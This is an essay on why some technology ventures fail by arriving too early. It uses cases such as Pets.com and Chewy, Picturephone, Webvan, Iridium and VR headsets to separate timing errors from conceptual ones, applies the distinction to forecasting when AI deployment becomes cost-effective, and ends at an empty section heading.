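# Right idea, wrong decade: timing errors in technology and forecasting when AI deployment pays

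## What it means for an idea to come too early

Some new products fail because they never work, or they work but find few buyers. Others fail because something they depend on is missing or still too expensive, and years later a different company sells nearly the same thing at a profit. Anyone forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will take over a kind of work runs into this problem. A system that can do a job may still cost more than the people who do it now, and employers may be slow to switch even after it costs less.

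Online pet food is the stock example. Pets.com opened in 1999, went public in February 2000 and announced its closure that November. It had lost $146.6 million by the end of September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pets.com Rolls Over, Prepares to Shut Down*, and Amazon's stake of about 30 percent was worth nothing. Chewy, which Ryan Cohen and Michael Day started in 2011, sells the same goods in much the same way. For the year to February 1, 2026, Chewy (2026) reported sales of $12.60 billion, net income of $222.8 million and 21.3 million active customers. The people behind Pets.com were right that Americans would buy dog food online, but being right did not help their investors.

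### Timing errors and conceptual errors

A timing error means backing an idea that later works, but doing so before the conditions it needs exist. If the idea would fail at any date, because it cannot work or too few people want it, the error is conceptual. The two can look identical when a venture fails. When Pets.com closed, the venture capitalist George Zachary diagnosed a conceptual error, telling the Los Angeles Times that the owner of a hungry dog would find it much easier to drive to the store than to order over the web. That may well have been true of most dog owners in 2000, but Chewy has since attracted enough customers to show that the idea can work.

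The changes in between were mostly in complements, the other things that must exist for a product to be worth using, as video calls need fast networks. Pets.com lacked several. Griffith (2015), in *9 startup ideas that were ahead of their time*, reported that only 43 percent of Americans used the internet in 2000, against 86 percent by 2015. In Volition Capital's *TechCrunch Interview with Ryan Cohen on Chewy.com and Its Fast-Approaching IPO*, Cohen said that in the Pets.com years people had dial-up connections and were uneasy about typing card numbers into websites, whereas later a 30-pound box could cross most of the country overnight. A Pets.com insider quoted in Tedium (2017), an online newsletter, recalled that the company employed more than 40 engineers and ran a server farm because nobody yet sold ready-made shop software that could grow with the business, and cloud computing did not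 exist.

These gaps did not all matter equally. The binding constraint is the one missing or too expensive input that keeps an idea from being profitable now. The company's accounts partly help to identify it. Pets.com's *Form 10-Q* (2000), a quarterly report to the American securities regulator, lists sales of $8.8 million for April to June 2000. The goods it sold cost $10.5 million, marketing cost $17.1 million and product development cost $2.3 million. If perfect shop software had existed and product development had cost nothing, the quarter's net loss would still have been about $21.8 million instead of $24.1 million. If the company had spent nothing on marketing and somehow kept every customer, it would still have lost about $7 million.

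So Pets.com was losing money on the sales themselves, because each dollar of sales cost it $1.20 in goods. Griffith blames delivery, arguing that it made no financial sense in 1999 to ship giant bags of pet food across the country. That is probably the best single explanation, though price-cutting among rivals also hurt, and the Associated Press (2019), in *Chewy.com hopes to overcome gnawing Wall Street memories*, counted at least nine online pet stores from those years. The gap was closing, as each dollar of sales had cost $2.24 in goods two quarters earlier. But at the rate its operations had used cash in the first half of 2000, the $37.2 million that Pets.com held at the end of June would last about four months. Richtmyer (2000), in *Pets.com at its tail end*, reported that the company sought investment or a sale from some 50 prospects, and fewer than eight would visit.

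Sometimes a backer can supply the missing complement instead of waiting for it. Stewart Brand's *The Media Lab* (1987) describes how American companies tried in the 1980s to sell information services on home television screens. One of them, the newspaper publisher Knight-Ridder, lost $50 million. France's state telephone company instead gave a small computer terminal free to anyone who wanted one. After four years two million were in use, with some 3,000 services on offer, and the company was clearing more than $100 million a year. The free terminals explain only part of the difference, since Brand also thought the American services were slow, costly and badly designed, but they removed an obstacle that no single seller of services could have removed.

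### Three dates that forecasts run together

A forecast that a technology will "arrive" by some year can refer to any of three dates. The capability date is when a system can first do a task to an acceptable standard. The break-even date is when using the system, with all costs included, first becomes cheaper than the existing method. The wide-use date is when a large share of those who would benefit from the system use it.

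An AI system that drafts letters for an insurance company reaches its capability date when the drafts are good enough to send. Whether it has reached break-even depends on the accepted-output cost, which is the full cost of one usable result, including failed attempts, human review and correction. If a clerk takes ten minutes to check a ten-cent draft but could write the letter in nine, the draft costs more. Even after the system breaks even, other insurers still have to hear of it, trust it and reorganize their offices around it. This spread of a technology among users over time, called diffusion, can take much longer than the invention did.

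Pets.com had passed its capability date. It took orders and delivered them, and it had about 443,000 customer accounts by June 2000. Break-even is harder to date, because prices are a poor guide to it while investors cover part of the cost. By 2018, millions of people routinely bought dog food online, but Chewy lost $267.9 million that year on revenue of $3.53 billion and, according to the Associated Press, had not made a profit since its founding. The three dates usually fall in the order given above, but a subsidy can bring about wide use before the service pays for itself.

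Infrastructure makes the problem worse. Warehouses, cables and data centers have a lead time, which is the delay between committing to build capacity and being able to use it. Builders therefore have to commit before they know the break-even date or the wide-use date, and sometimes before they know the capability date. Pets.com overcommitted, spending $9.8 million on fixed assets in the first half of 2000, months before it closed. Chewy ran short of capacity. As Cohen told it, the outside firms that ran its warehouses did not fully believe its sales projections, and by the end of 2013 they could not handle any more orders. Chewy leased 400,000 square feet in Pennsylvania and needed about nine months to learn to run its own warehouse. Buyers of compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, now face the same problem on a much larger scale.

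### Foreseeing what, but not when

In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues from cases like Pets.com that people often foresee what will be possible and wanted but rarely when, and that the rewards usually go to a latecomer. In his account, an attractive idea constantly draws optimistic founders, most of whom start before the missing pieces exist and fail. Eventually someone happens to start just as the pieces come together and takes the market. Waiting cautiously also fails, because the opportunity has passed by the time everyone can see it.

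Branwen's main example is Brand's book. In 1986 Brand spent three months working at the Media Lab, a new $45 million laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studied electronic communication. He recorded the expectations of its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, who said that all transmission would become digital and that he saw no reason for anyone to keep working with analog sound, film or video. Negroponte was right, though American full-power television stations kept broadcasting in analog until 2009. He also thought that sports and elections would probably still be broadcast live, but that viewers would watch nearly everything else at other times. Streaming has made that the normal way to watch a drama series, though scheduled television survives. Since 1979 he had also been arguing that broadcasting, publishing and computing were merging, using a diagram that showed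 them as three overlapping circles, with a version for the year 2000. Branwen finds the lab's expectations remarkably accurate and is struck by how few future millionaires appear in the book.

Brand's book supports Branwen's claim that the lab got the direction right better than his claim that it got the timing wrong. Most of the book's forecasts have no dates. Brand wrote that he avoided "future" numbers because the book was meant to be nonfiction, so readers can check the lab's sense of direction but can seldom show that it got a year wrong. The judgment that the lab's people were a few years off is largely Branwen's own, based on what happened next.

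The predictions were also less precise than they look in retrospect. Brand quoted the publisher Barry Richman, who expected "dense media" such as compact discs to replace paper as surely as papyrus had replaced clay. Encyclopedias did leave paper, but they moved to the web after a period on disc. Someone who built a disc factory on Richman's forecast would have understood what readers wanted but invested in the wrong technology. Negroponte's bolder prediction, that traditional mass media would "essentially disappear", has not come true either.

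Selection is also a problem, because an author who starts from things that eventually succeeded will nearly always find that somebody predicted them. That doesn't show what share of confident predictions come true. Brand himself called the paperless office one of the "classic misdirections of technological forecasting", along with energy too cheap to meter. Many offices now use very little paper, so he may have judged that prediction too soon. Branwen doesn't count how often latecomers win, either. Amazon is an awkward case for him because it was selling online before the crash, owned nearly a third of Pets.com, and survived to dominate the business.

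### Who pays for being early

An investor who is right about an idea but wrong about its date can go bankrupt, and even certainty about the outcome may be hard to use. Branwen imagines somebody in 2000 who knows that by 2010 the founder of the most successful social network will be worth at least $10 billion. Facebook did not exist yet, so there were no shares to buy, and most of the existing companies that looked like candidates lost. Kodak and Polaroid sponsored the Media Lab, which gave them as good a view of digital media as a company could buy in 1987, and both later went bankrupt.

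The opposite mistake, taking a timing error for a conceptual one, also costs money. Cohen said that venture capitalists turned Chewy down almost every time, and he listed the fate of Pets.com among the reasons, along with competition from Amazon and his lack of a college degree. Volition Capital did invest, and PetSmart bought the company in 2017 for $3.35 billion, according to Fortune's *Ryan Cohen*. The idea was still expensive at the later date. In early 2026 Chewy still carried an accumulated deficit of $1.36 billion, about nine times Pets.com's total losses by September 2000. Chewy found people willing to finance losses on that scale, whereas Pets.com could not raise the roughly $20 million that one analyst thought it needed to continue.

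A failed attempt may still benefit society by teaching something. Branwen's example is Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician who tried to build a programmable mechanical computer. It was hopeless as a commercial product, but a prototype could have shown that such machines were possible and that slow, bulky mechanical logic was what held them back. Others could then have worked on better logic and returned to the design once they had it. Such a prototype has option value, which is the value of keeping a decision open until more is known. But the lesson helps only if somebody remembers it, and Babbage's successors largely forgot his work and reinvented it piecemeal, with delays. Nine failed pet stores also probably didn't teach the world much more than three would have. Branwen still thinks society gains from people who retry failed ideas, and likens them to a gambler who keeps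 testing slot machines with unknown payouts, since customers get most of the benefit of a success while the founders bear the losses from a failure.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s and now runs a venture capital firm, defended that decade's internet ideas in 2014. "They were all correct," he said, in a remark that Branwen quotes. "I think they were just early." Investors have a harsher saying, which Griffith repeats, that "the only thing worse than being wrong is being early." On this view, "early" is a flattering word for wrong, because anyone who invests in a company is betting that it will pay off before the money runs out. The timing is part of that bet, and a backer who misjudges it is wrong about what matters.

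The harsher view is right about the bet, but it goes too far if it means that Pets.com was no different from a product nobody will ever want. The distinction determines whether anyone should try again, and the investors who turned down Chewy misjudged it. Andreessen's "all" is too generous, because some revivals have stayed small. A co-founder of Kozmo.com, a same-day delivery service that collapsed in the dot-com crash, started a successor that had fewer than 100,000 customers after ten years. And with no deadline attached, "early" can excuse any failure. Griffith's list ends with Google Glass, the computer worn as spectacles, which she described in 2015 as "just a little ahead of its time". To make that claim checkable, she would have had to name what was missing and say how anyone would know when it had arrived.

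## Five products that failed and later succeeded

AT&T's video telephone, General Magic's pocket communicator, the online grocer Webvan, the Iridium satellite phone and the first virtual reality headsets all lost their backers a great deal of money. Other people later found customers for similar products, although the virtual reality business is still small and loses billions. It is easier to identify what the originals were missing in hindsight. Most of the later products also differed from them in design or in how they made money, so waiting alone would not have saved the originals.

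### Picturephone and video calls

In 1964 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, opened public video-calling booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. In 1970 the company introduced a version for offices and homes in Pittsburgh, with a black-and-white screen about five inches square. It cost $160 a month, including 30 minutes of calls, according to Engadget.

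AT&T predicted that its Picturephone would have 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. Pittsburgh had 33 sets a year after the launch and five by July 1974, according to BizTech (2017). About 450 were in use nationally in 1973, when AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationwide. BizTech repeats an estimate that research and development between 1966 and 1973 cost half a billion dollars, more than $1 million for every set in use.

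The company had some evidence for its optimism. In Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of its journal, the executive Julius Molnar predicted that Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the end of the century. People who used it regularly between Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters told him that seeing a face added a lot to a call. A trial of 41 sets at the manufacturer Westinghouse also got an "enthusiastic" reception. But all 41 were in one company's offices, so anyone with a set had colleagues to call. A year after the launch, a paying customer in Pittsburgh could reach at most 32 other sets, and AT&T did not yet offer long-distance video.

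Transmitting Picturephone's video was very expensive. An ordinary call used one pair of copper wires, but a Picturephone call needed three, with one pair for sound and one for the picture in each direction, making two picture pairs. The picture wires also needed a device about every mile to correct the signal. The picture used 1 megahertz of bandwidth, roughly 300 times as much as a voice. On one of the long-distance cable systems Bell Labs planned to use, two video calls would use capacity that could carry 600 ordinary calls.

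That is enough to explain the failure in the 1970s, but cheaper videophones failed too. In 1992 AT&T introduced the VideoPhone 2500, which worked over a single ordinary telephone line and cost about $1,500. According to Digital Trends, the company cut the price by $500 the next year and gave up by 1995. Hackaday's *Where Are Our Video Phones* (2022) puts sales at about 30,000 units, which would have brought in at most $45 million. The picture refreshed at rates ranging from ten times a second to once every three seconds.

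By the mid-2000s, cost was barely an obstacle to video calling. *When Media Are New* (2010), Carey and Elton's scholarly history of new communication products, notes that a webcam cost $50 to $100 and most calling software was free. Few people made video calls often, although some mobile phones had offered them since 2001. Carey and Elton concluded that video mattered very little for everyday communication. They also expected that most business meetings would never create much demand for it, however cheap and well designed it became, because people on an audio call can move around and do other things.

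Picturephone's failure looked like good evidence that the idea itself was wrong. *Invention & Technology* called it "an elaborate solution in search of a problem" and argued that most people don't want to see or be seen by the person they are talking to. *Prospects for video telephony* had defended the idea against an earlier critic, citing trials in which people kept using videophones and predicting that households would use them mainly for routine social calls.

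The paper was right about the social calls. In 2010 Apple put a front-facing camera and its FaceTime calling service on the iPhone. People no longer had to buy a videophone, because they bought a phone for other reasons and found that many of their relatives had one too. The main obstacle in 1970 had been transmission cost, but by 2005 it was probably the shortage of people to call and the nuisance of arranging a call at a computer. In *Timing Technology*, Branwen says the old videophones "simply weren't good enough", which doesn't fit the webcam years very well, since Carey and Elton describe the early webcam picture as markedly worse than Picturephone's.

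Office meetings moved to video later, when the pandemic of 2020 left many firms with no alternative. Zoom, a video-meeting company founded in 2011, more than quadrupled its revenue in a year, to $2.65 billion. Apple profited by offering free video calls to make its phones more attractive, whereas AT&T had charged for both the equipment and the minutes.

AT&T might have built a small Picturephone business sooner. A trial in Phoenix, Arizona, linked a jail annex with the public defender's office. Carey and Elton report that lawyers and prisoners communicated more and that the city wanted to pay to keep the system. AT&T decided that courts and jails alone could not support an affordable service. The Swedish manufacturer Ericsson planned to start within single corporate sites, where each buyer would have had somebody to call, and connect the sites later. It also decided against a launch. Neither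 company alone could have produced the cheap broadband and camera phones of 2010.

### General Magic and the smartphone

General Magic began as a project inside Apple in 1989 and became a separate company in 1990. It wanted to put messages, a calendar and online shopping on a device that people would carry everywhere. It wrote the software, and its partners built the hardware. Sony's Magic Link cost $995 (Sony, 1994), and Motorola's Envoy cost $1,500, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*.

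Neither device sold well. *Sony Magic Link*, a page on a hobbyist's website about old computers, quotes the co-founder Andy Hertzfeld as saying that the company hoped to sell 100,000 of the first Sony model and sold about 15,000. The page gives no source for the quotation, but the company's accounts are consistent with weak sales. General Magic (1996) reported that licensing revenue had fallen from $2.7 million in the third quarter of 1995 to $0.2 million a year later. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 1996 was $33.2 million.

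By March 2002 General Magic's accumulated deficit had reached $346.0 million, according to its *Form 10-Q* for that quarter. The communicator did not cause all of it, because the company had since moved into voice services. Most of its revenue by then came from OnStar, a General Motors subsidiary for which it ran a voice-controlled information service. General Magic went out of business later that year.

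The connection limited these devices most. The Magic Link plugged into a telephone socket and received data at 2,400 bits per second, so a one-megabyte photograph would have taken almost an hour to arrive. The Envoy had a radio, but it ran at only 4,800 bits per second. IEEE Spectrum describes its network coverage as sketchy and says that data charges could reach $400 a month or more. The slow processor and unlit screen were also drawbacks.

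General Magic's pocket communicator was a timing error, but its reliance on a private network looks more like a conceptual mistake that waiting would not have fixed. The company designed its system around PersonaLink, an AT&T network on which small programs called agents would search and shop on the user's behalf. An engineer quoted in *Sony Magic Link* recalled that a test server ran out of resources after starting 500 agents that did nothing. The bigger problem was the public internet, where anyone could offer a service without AT&T's permission. In April 1996, *AT&T May Drop PersonaLink* reported General Magic's warning that the internet's growth might have doomed the network. AT&T closed it that August, when it had about 10,000 subscribers.

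General Magic may also have attempted too much. Gizmodo blames delays and a growing list of features, and points to the $300 Palm Pilot of 1996, which worked within the limits of the hardware. The Pilot sold well without a wireless connection. Its co-creator Donna Dubinsky explains in the Computer History Museum's *Computing in Your Pocket* that Palm took the electronic organizers people already bought and connected them to a personal computer. General Magic could have built a similar organizer, but the communicator still had to wait for a usable network.

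*Timing Technology* reproduces a 2013 interview in which Eric Jackson remembered expecting smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and being "disappointed over and over again". Apple's iPhone went on sale in 2007 from $499, with American plans that included unlimited data starting at about $60 a month. It opened ordinary web pages, and from 2008 outside developers could sell programs for it. Mobile operators had paid for the networks, and makers of other phones and portable devices had brought down the cost of screens, chips and batteries.

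Apple and Google made most of the profit. Some of General Magic's people also did well, including Tony Fadell, whom IEEE Spectrum credits as a co-inventor of the iPhone. They took what they had learned to other companies, so General Magic's shareholders didn't benefit from it.

### Webvan and Instacart

Webvan opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1999. It sold groceries online at about supermarket prices, delivered them within a half-hour window the customer chose, and charged nothing for delivery on larger orders. It signed a contract worth about $1 billion to build about two dozen more automated warehouses long before its first had covered its costs. It went bankrupt in July 2001, having lost more than $1 billion of investors' money, as Griffith reports.

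The online grocer lacked enough orders for each warehouse. As an illustration, suppose a warehouse and its vans cost $100,000 a day to run, nearly all of it fixed. With 8,000 orders a day, each order has to cover $12.50 of that. With 2,000 orders, each has to cover $50. A grocer may keep about $25 from a $100 basket after paying for the food, so the same warehouse can make money at the first volume and lose it quickly at the second. Opening in more cities did not help because each one added another large building to fill, at a time when fewer than half of Americans were online.

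Instacart, which started in 2012, relied on the supermarkets that Webvan had tried to replace. A customer ordered on a phone, and a shopper, usually a contractor paid by the job, collected the goods from a supermarket and delivered them. Instacart owned no warehouses, vans or food, so most of its costs arose only when somebody placed an order, and it could enter a city without building anything there. It also earned money from supermarkets and from food brands that advertised in its app.

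The idea of sending shoppers into supermarkets was already available to Webvan in 1999. Peapod, founded in 1989, had done it for years, but it nearly ran out of money in 2000 before the Dutch grocer Ahold bought control. Peapod could not send a new order to a worker already in the shop, or ask a customer by phone whether another brand of yogurt would do. Smartphones made both easy, and Griffith notes that more than half of Americans carried one by 2015. Success probably required both smartphones and the cheaper design of using existing supermarkets.

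Webvan's warehouses might also have worked. The British grocer Ocado used the same method and has survived, though usually at a loss. It began deliveries in 2002 from an automated warehouse, in a densely populated area and with an established supermarket chain as its partner. *Timing Technology* jokingly calls both Ocado and Instacart repeats of Webvan "minus the bankruptcy", but Instacart did not really use Webvan's method. Webvan had no control over when smartphones arrived, but it could have waited to order more warehouses until the first had enough orders to use its full capacity.

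Instacart made a net profit of $457 million in 2024. Its early investors did well, including the venture capital firm Sequoia, which had also backed Webvan. Those who invested in 2021 valued the company at $39 billion, but it was worth only about $10 billion when it went public in 2023. Mick Mountz, a former Webvan employee, later founded the warehouse robot maker Kiva, which Amazon bought for $775 million in 2012.

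### Iridium and Starlink

Engineers at Motorola conceived Iridium in the late 1980s as a satellite phone system that would work anywhere on Earth. It used 66 satellites and cost about $5 billion. When service began in November 1998, a handset cost around $3,000 and calls cost several dollars a minute. The company operating Iridium filed for bankruptcy nine months later.

Iridium was arguably too late for the customers it wanted. When Motorola began the project, business travelers had few ways to make a mobile call abroad. By 1998, ordinary mobile networks covered most of the cities they visited, and ordinary mobile phones were smaller and cheaper than Iridium's and worked indoors, where Iridium's generally did not. Motorola and its partners spent so long building the system that a rival technology took most of the market before they finished.

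Wall Street analysts missed this as well. Carey and Elton report that the analysts' consensus forecast in 1998 was 30 million satellite phone subscribers by 2006, and that the actual number was about half a million. Branwen blames "bizarrely self-sabotaging decisions" by Motorola and writes that Iridium found its market once Motorola was gone. Better management would hardly have closed the gap, though Motorola may well have managed Iridium badly. Even after the reorganization, there was only one customer for every sixty the analysts had forecast.

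After Iridium went bankrupt, a group of investors bought the whole system for $25 million, or half a cent for each dollar spent on it, and the American military signed on as a customer. The new owners could sustain the business by serving people outside mobile coverage, such as oil workers, emergency crews and soldiers. The same satellites broke even because earlier investors had absorbed the cost of building them, as also happened with some railways and fibre-optic networks. Iridium replaced its satellites with a new generation between 2017 and 2019. By 2025 it had roughly 2.5 million subscribers, most of them tracking and monitoring devices.

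Starlink, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, sells a different product from Iridium's, although it is often described as the same idea at the right time. It provides broadband internet through a dish fixed to a home, ship or vehicle, whereas Iridium's first satellites were built for voice and very slow data. In 1998 few households would have paid much for broadband from space. Launch costs had also fallen by the time SpaceX launched 60 Starlink satellites on one rocket in May 2019. SpaceX could recover and reuse the most expensive part of that rocket, while Iridium had to buy its launches from other companies. Iridium's second-generation satellites went up on SpaceX rockets, so it benefited from the same improvement.

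Starlink had about nine million customers by the end of 2025, and SpaceX's shareholders gained the most. SpaceX had itself lowered the binding constraint, the cost of reaching orbit, but that took most of two decades of building rockets, which other customers helped pay for. Motorola could hardly have done the same as a side project to a telephone service.

### Virtual reality headsets

A virtual reality headset puts a screen in front of each eye and changes the picture as the wearer's head moves. By the end of the 1980s, computer scientist Jaron Lanier's company, VPL Research, was selling headsets for about $9,400. A complete system, including computers, could cost more than $200,000. VPL later went bankrupt. Nintendo released a far cheaper device, the Virtual Boy, in 1995, but Griffith notes that it was uncomfortable and showed only one color. Nintendo discontinued it the next year.

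Nobody seems to have added up the losses. In an interview quoted in *Timing Technology*, Lanier guessed that companies had probably spent more on consumer headsets, adjusted for inflation, than the roughly $2.3 billion Facebook later paid for the headset maker Oculus. His guess is hard to check because it includes large projects that the public never saw.

Lanier blames the cost of components such as sensors, displays and batteries. Early systems also needed magnetic, ultrasonic or optical equipment in the room to track the wearer's head. A modern headset does this with its own cameras, but the computing power required would once have been far too expensive. No headset project could have fixed these problems with its own budget. Small, sharp screens became cheap because manufacturers made them for billions of smartphones.

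Palmer Luckey, who founded Oculus, says instead that people were not looking. He claims somebody could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 by mid-2008. He also thinks academics had little reason to announce that virtual reality was useless for now and that they should work on something else for 20 years.

The two accounts mostly concern different years, so both can be right. Lanier describes the 1980s and 1990s, when the parts cost too much. If Luckey is right, cost was less of an obstacle by 2008, four years before Oculus raised money from the public in 2012. Two things weaken his claim somewhat. He made it after the fact, and spending $500 on one headset is very different from making a product that a company can sell and support. Oculus didn't deliver its first consumer model until 2016, and it cost $599 and required a powerful computer. Still, he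 is probably right that the parts were ready before most companies noticed.

Luckey and his early backers made a great deal of money when Facebook, now Meta, bought Oculus in 2014, but Meta has not profited from the purchase. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost $19.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $2.2 billion. Going into 2026, headset sales across the industry were a few million a year, compared with more than a billion for smartphones.

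That is a real market, mainly for games and some kinds of training, but it isn't yet close to the commercial success its backers paid for. More than 35 years after VPL's first headsets, the evidence fits two explanations. Headsets may still be too heavy and awkward, in which case Meta is making another timing error. Or most people may not want to wear a screen on their face for long, in which case a better headset would not help much. People had the same argument about video calls for decades, and those who said nobody wanted them were wrong. But that is only one case, and video calls spread after people no longer had to buy a separate device, which VR users still have to do.

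Each gap in the table is the time between the first commercial offer and the launch of the later product. Picturephone's gap starts with the 1970 office and home service.

| Failed product | Binding constraint | Source of the improvement | Gap in years | Could the first firm have hastened it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturephone | Transmission cost, then too few people to call | Broadband and camera phones | 40 | Slightly, by starting with small groups of users |
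| General Magic's communicator | Slow, expensive mobile data | Mobile operators and makers of phone parts | 13 | No, but it could have sold a simpler organizer |
| Webvan | Too few orders per warehouse | Smartphones, and a design without warehouses | 13 | Partly, by expanding more slowly |
| Iridium | Too few customers to repay construction | Bankruptcy for Iridium, cheaper launches for Starlink | 2 to relaunch, 22 to Starlink | Hardly, without its own rocket business |
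| Virtual reality headsets | Component cost, then perhaps comfort or demand | Smartphone manufacturing | About 27 to a consumer headset, with no mass market yet | No |

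## How to tell a timing error from a mistaken idea

The claim that an idea came too early is hard to disprove. A later success shows that the idea could work, but after another failure its supporters can always propose a later date. Branwen accepts this in *Timing Technology*, arguing that no number of failures proves people should stop trying a good idea, and that repeated failure is only a reason to try it less often.

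Andreessen (pmarca, 2014) wrote in *Timing of Ideas*, posted on Twitter, that almost all Silicon Valley start-up ideas from "qualified founders" are great ideas, and that most of them work if you follow them for several decades. He gave no count and did not say which founders are qualified or how many decades to wait. Taken literally, his claim implies that most failed start-up ideas are worth funding again.

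A backer who says an idea is "too early" should say in advance what is missing and what would show that the idea is bad. Five questions help, though each can lead to a wrong answer.

### Questions to ask in advance

One test is whether the backer can name the missing input and say how much of it would be enough. In *Celebrating 25 years of Building Companies that Improve the World*, Bill Gross, who founded the start-up incubator Idealab, describes Z.com, an online entertainment company that Idealab launched around 2000. Idealab signed up the comedians Chris Rock and Adam Sandler, but only about 20 percent of the market had broadband, and viewers had to install awkward browser plug-ins. Z.com failed. A few years later, broadband passed 50 percent, a better plug-in came out, and YouTube took off.

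"Half the market has broadband" is the right kind of claim because anyone can check it. But Gross named that threshold afterwards, and even now the date it was met depends on who counts as the market. In 2004, broadband reached half of Americans who used the internet at home, but it did not reach half of all adults until around 2008, more than a year after Google bought YouTube.

It also matters who will supply the missing input. Smartphone sales funded the development of cheaper screens that headsets could also use. If nobody else wants the improvement, waiting achieves little and the backer has to pay for the development, as SpaceX did with reusable rockets.

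The required level can also move, because the existing product keeps improving. Kapoor and Adner (2021), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied ten changes of technology between 1972 and 2009 in the machines that print circuits onto computer chips. They attribute the speed of each change to obstacles in the new technology's surroundings and to how much the old technology could still improve. A backer who says that a device will sell once it costs $500 should also say what the alternative will cost by then.

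Sales and praise are weak evidence of demand, since people buy many things that they later stop using. It is stronger evidence if people who have the product, and everything it depends on, keep using it. In Stanford eCorner's *Are Technologies Ahead of Their Time?* (2004), the venture capitalist Ann Winblad said that her firm's checklist includes whether customers are "real or imaginary". She admitted that investors who love a team and its technology often fund companies whose customers are imaginary.

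Her example was a company her firm backed in 1991 that wrote software for touch-screen handheld computers. She thought it was too early, and that 2004 would have been a good year to start it. That date is doubtful, because the Palm Pilot had sold well from 1996 and the iPhone didn't arrive until 2007. Even in hindsight, an experienced investor may have misjudged the right moment by most of a decade.

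A backer should then imagine that the missing input is free. If the product would still run into a physical limit, or if few people would use it, a cheaper input will not make it succeed.

The remaining question, which can't be answered until somebody succeeds, is whether the later product kept the original idea. Webvan looks like a timing error if its idea was selling groceries online, but more like a mistake if its idea was building automated warehouses in two dozen cities at once. Almost any failed idea eventually comes true if it is described loosely enough. The best protection against this is to write down at the start which features are essential.

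### Nuclear aircraft, 3D television and supersonic flight

The United States began work on a nuclear-powered military aircraft in 1946. With a reactor on board, a plane could stay in the air for weeks without refueling. *Giving Wings To The Atom* records that an official study predicted in 1948 that such an aircraft would be feasible within 15 to 20 years, at a cost of $2 billion. The government canceled the program in March 1961, after spending $1.04 billion. According to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an audit for Congress, no airplane had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype. President Kennedy told Congress that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion, according to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*.

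The nuclear aircraft's backers could name the missing input and put a number on it. A reactor needs a heavy shield to protect the people around it. Rom (1971), in *Airbreathing Nuclear Propulsion*, a NASA memorandum, put its weight at 350,000 to 450,000 pounds. But a nuclear powerplant's weight grows only as the square root of its power. An aircraft four times as heavy needs four times the power, but its powerplant is only twice as heavy, so the powerplant's share of the total weight halves. Rom calculated that an aircraft had to weigh at least a million pounds before its payload could exceed 15 percent of its weight.

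Aircraft were also getting bigger for reasons unrelated to reactors. Rom pointed out that the Boeing 747 and the Lockheed C-5, a military transport, already weighed almost a million pounds. By these two tests, the nuclear aircraft was a timing error.

The Airbus A380 airliner, which entered service in 2007, can take off at more than 1.2 million pounds, but nobody has built a nuclear aircraft of that size. Shield weight was the easiest obstacle for engineers to measure, but it wasn't the only one. A reactor must not break open in a crash, and even after it shuts down, it keeps producing heat that can melt its container. NASA crashed five model containers into reinforced concrete at up to 400 miles per hour and none leaked, but the models were idealized and had no working reactor inside. Rom also listed public acceptance among the key problems, but didn't say how safe the aircraft would have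 to be for the public to accept it.

Military demand for the nuclear aircraft was also weak. GAO found that the Defense Department kept changing the program's aims. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was developing the reactor, warned that it would be "deplorable" to finish one and then discover that no military requirement existed. By 1961 bombers could refuel in the air, and long-range missiles could do much of their work. A lighter shield would not have changed that. On present evidence the nuclear aircraft was a mistaken idea, although its backers passed the test that most failed companies never attempt.

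3D television is a simpler case. After the film *Avatar* drew huge audiences in late 2009, manufacturers began selling televisions that used special glasses to show each eye a different picture. Within a few years many ordinary sets included the feature, so households often had it without seeking it out. The BBC estimated that about half of the British homes with a suitable set watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 Olympics in 3D, but only about one in twenty watched the Queen's Christmas message in 3D that year. The BBC suspended its 3D programs in 2013, and the last big manufacturers dropped the feature in 2017.

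Most people who had 3D television stopped using it, which suggests that they didn't much want it. Its defenders can blame the glasses and say that the missing input is a screen that works without them. Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld game console released in 2011, showed 3D pictures without glasses, and the console and its variants sold about 76 million units. But in 2013 Nintendo added a cheaper version that played the same games in 2D, and its next console had no 3D. The 3DS had a small screen for one player, so it doesn't settle whether people would want a living-room television with glasses-free 3D. Still, people seem to enjoy 3D as an occasional treat, as in cinemas, but not for everyday viewing.

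Supersonic passenger flight is harder to classify. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Some of them paid very high fares year after year, so there was demand, but not nearly enough to repay the British and French governments for developing it. Two of the obstacles are physical. At cruising speed, Concorde got less than half as much lift per unit of drag as a 747, so it burned far more fuel per passenger. It also produced a sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land.

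Boom Supersonic, an American company founded in 2014, argues that Concorde came too early. It plans an airliner with 60 to 80 seats, and its small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. That June, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. Boom says that at moderate supersonic speeds and suitable altitudes the sonic boom need not reach the ground, but flying at those lower speeds saves less time. Engines are another difficulty, since Rolls-Royce stopped working with the company in 2022 and Boom has been designing its own. In late 2025 it announced that it would also sell a version of the engine as a generator for data centers, and those sales may help pay for its development.

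Meanwhile, slower flights have improved, since business travelers can now sleep on a flat bed or work online. Boom aims to make money at roughly today's business-class fares. The problem is physical if fuel costs prevent a certified aircraft from doing that, but it is demand if the aircraft could do it and the seats stay empty. No airline has flown Boom's aircraft yet, so either side could still be right.

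The tests give wrong answers in both directions. In 1971 the nuclear aircraft looked early because there was a clear threshold and an independent trend toward reaching it. In 2005 video calling looked like a mistaken idea because it was cheap but still unpopular, and few people had identified camera phones as the missing input. Someone who asked whether launch costs were falling on their own would have advised SpaceX not to start.

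### How often pioneers fail

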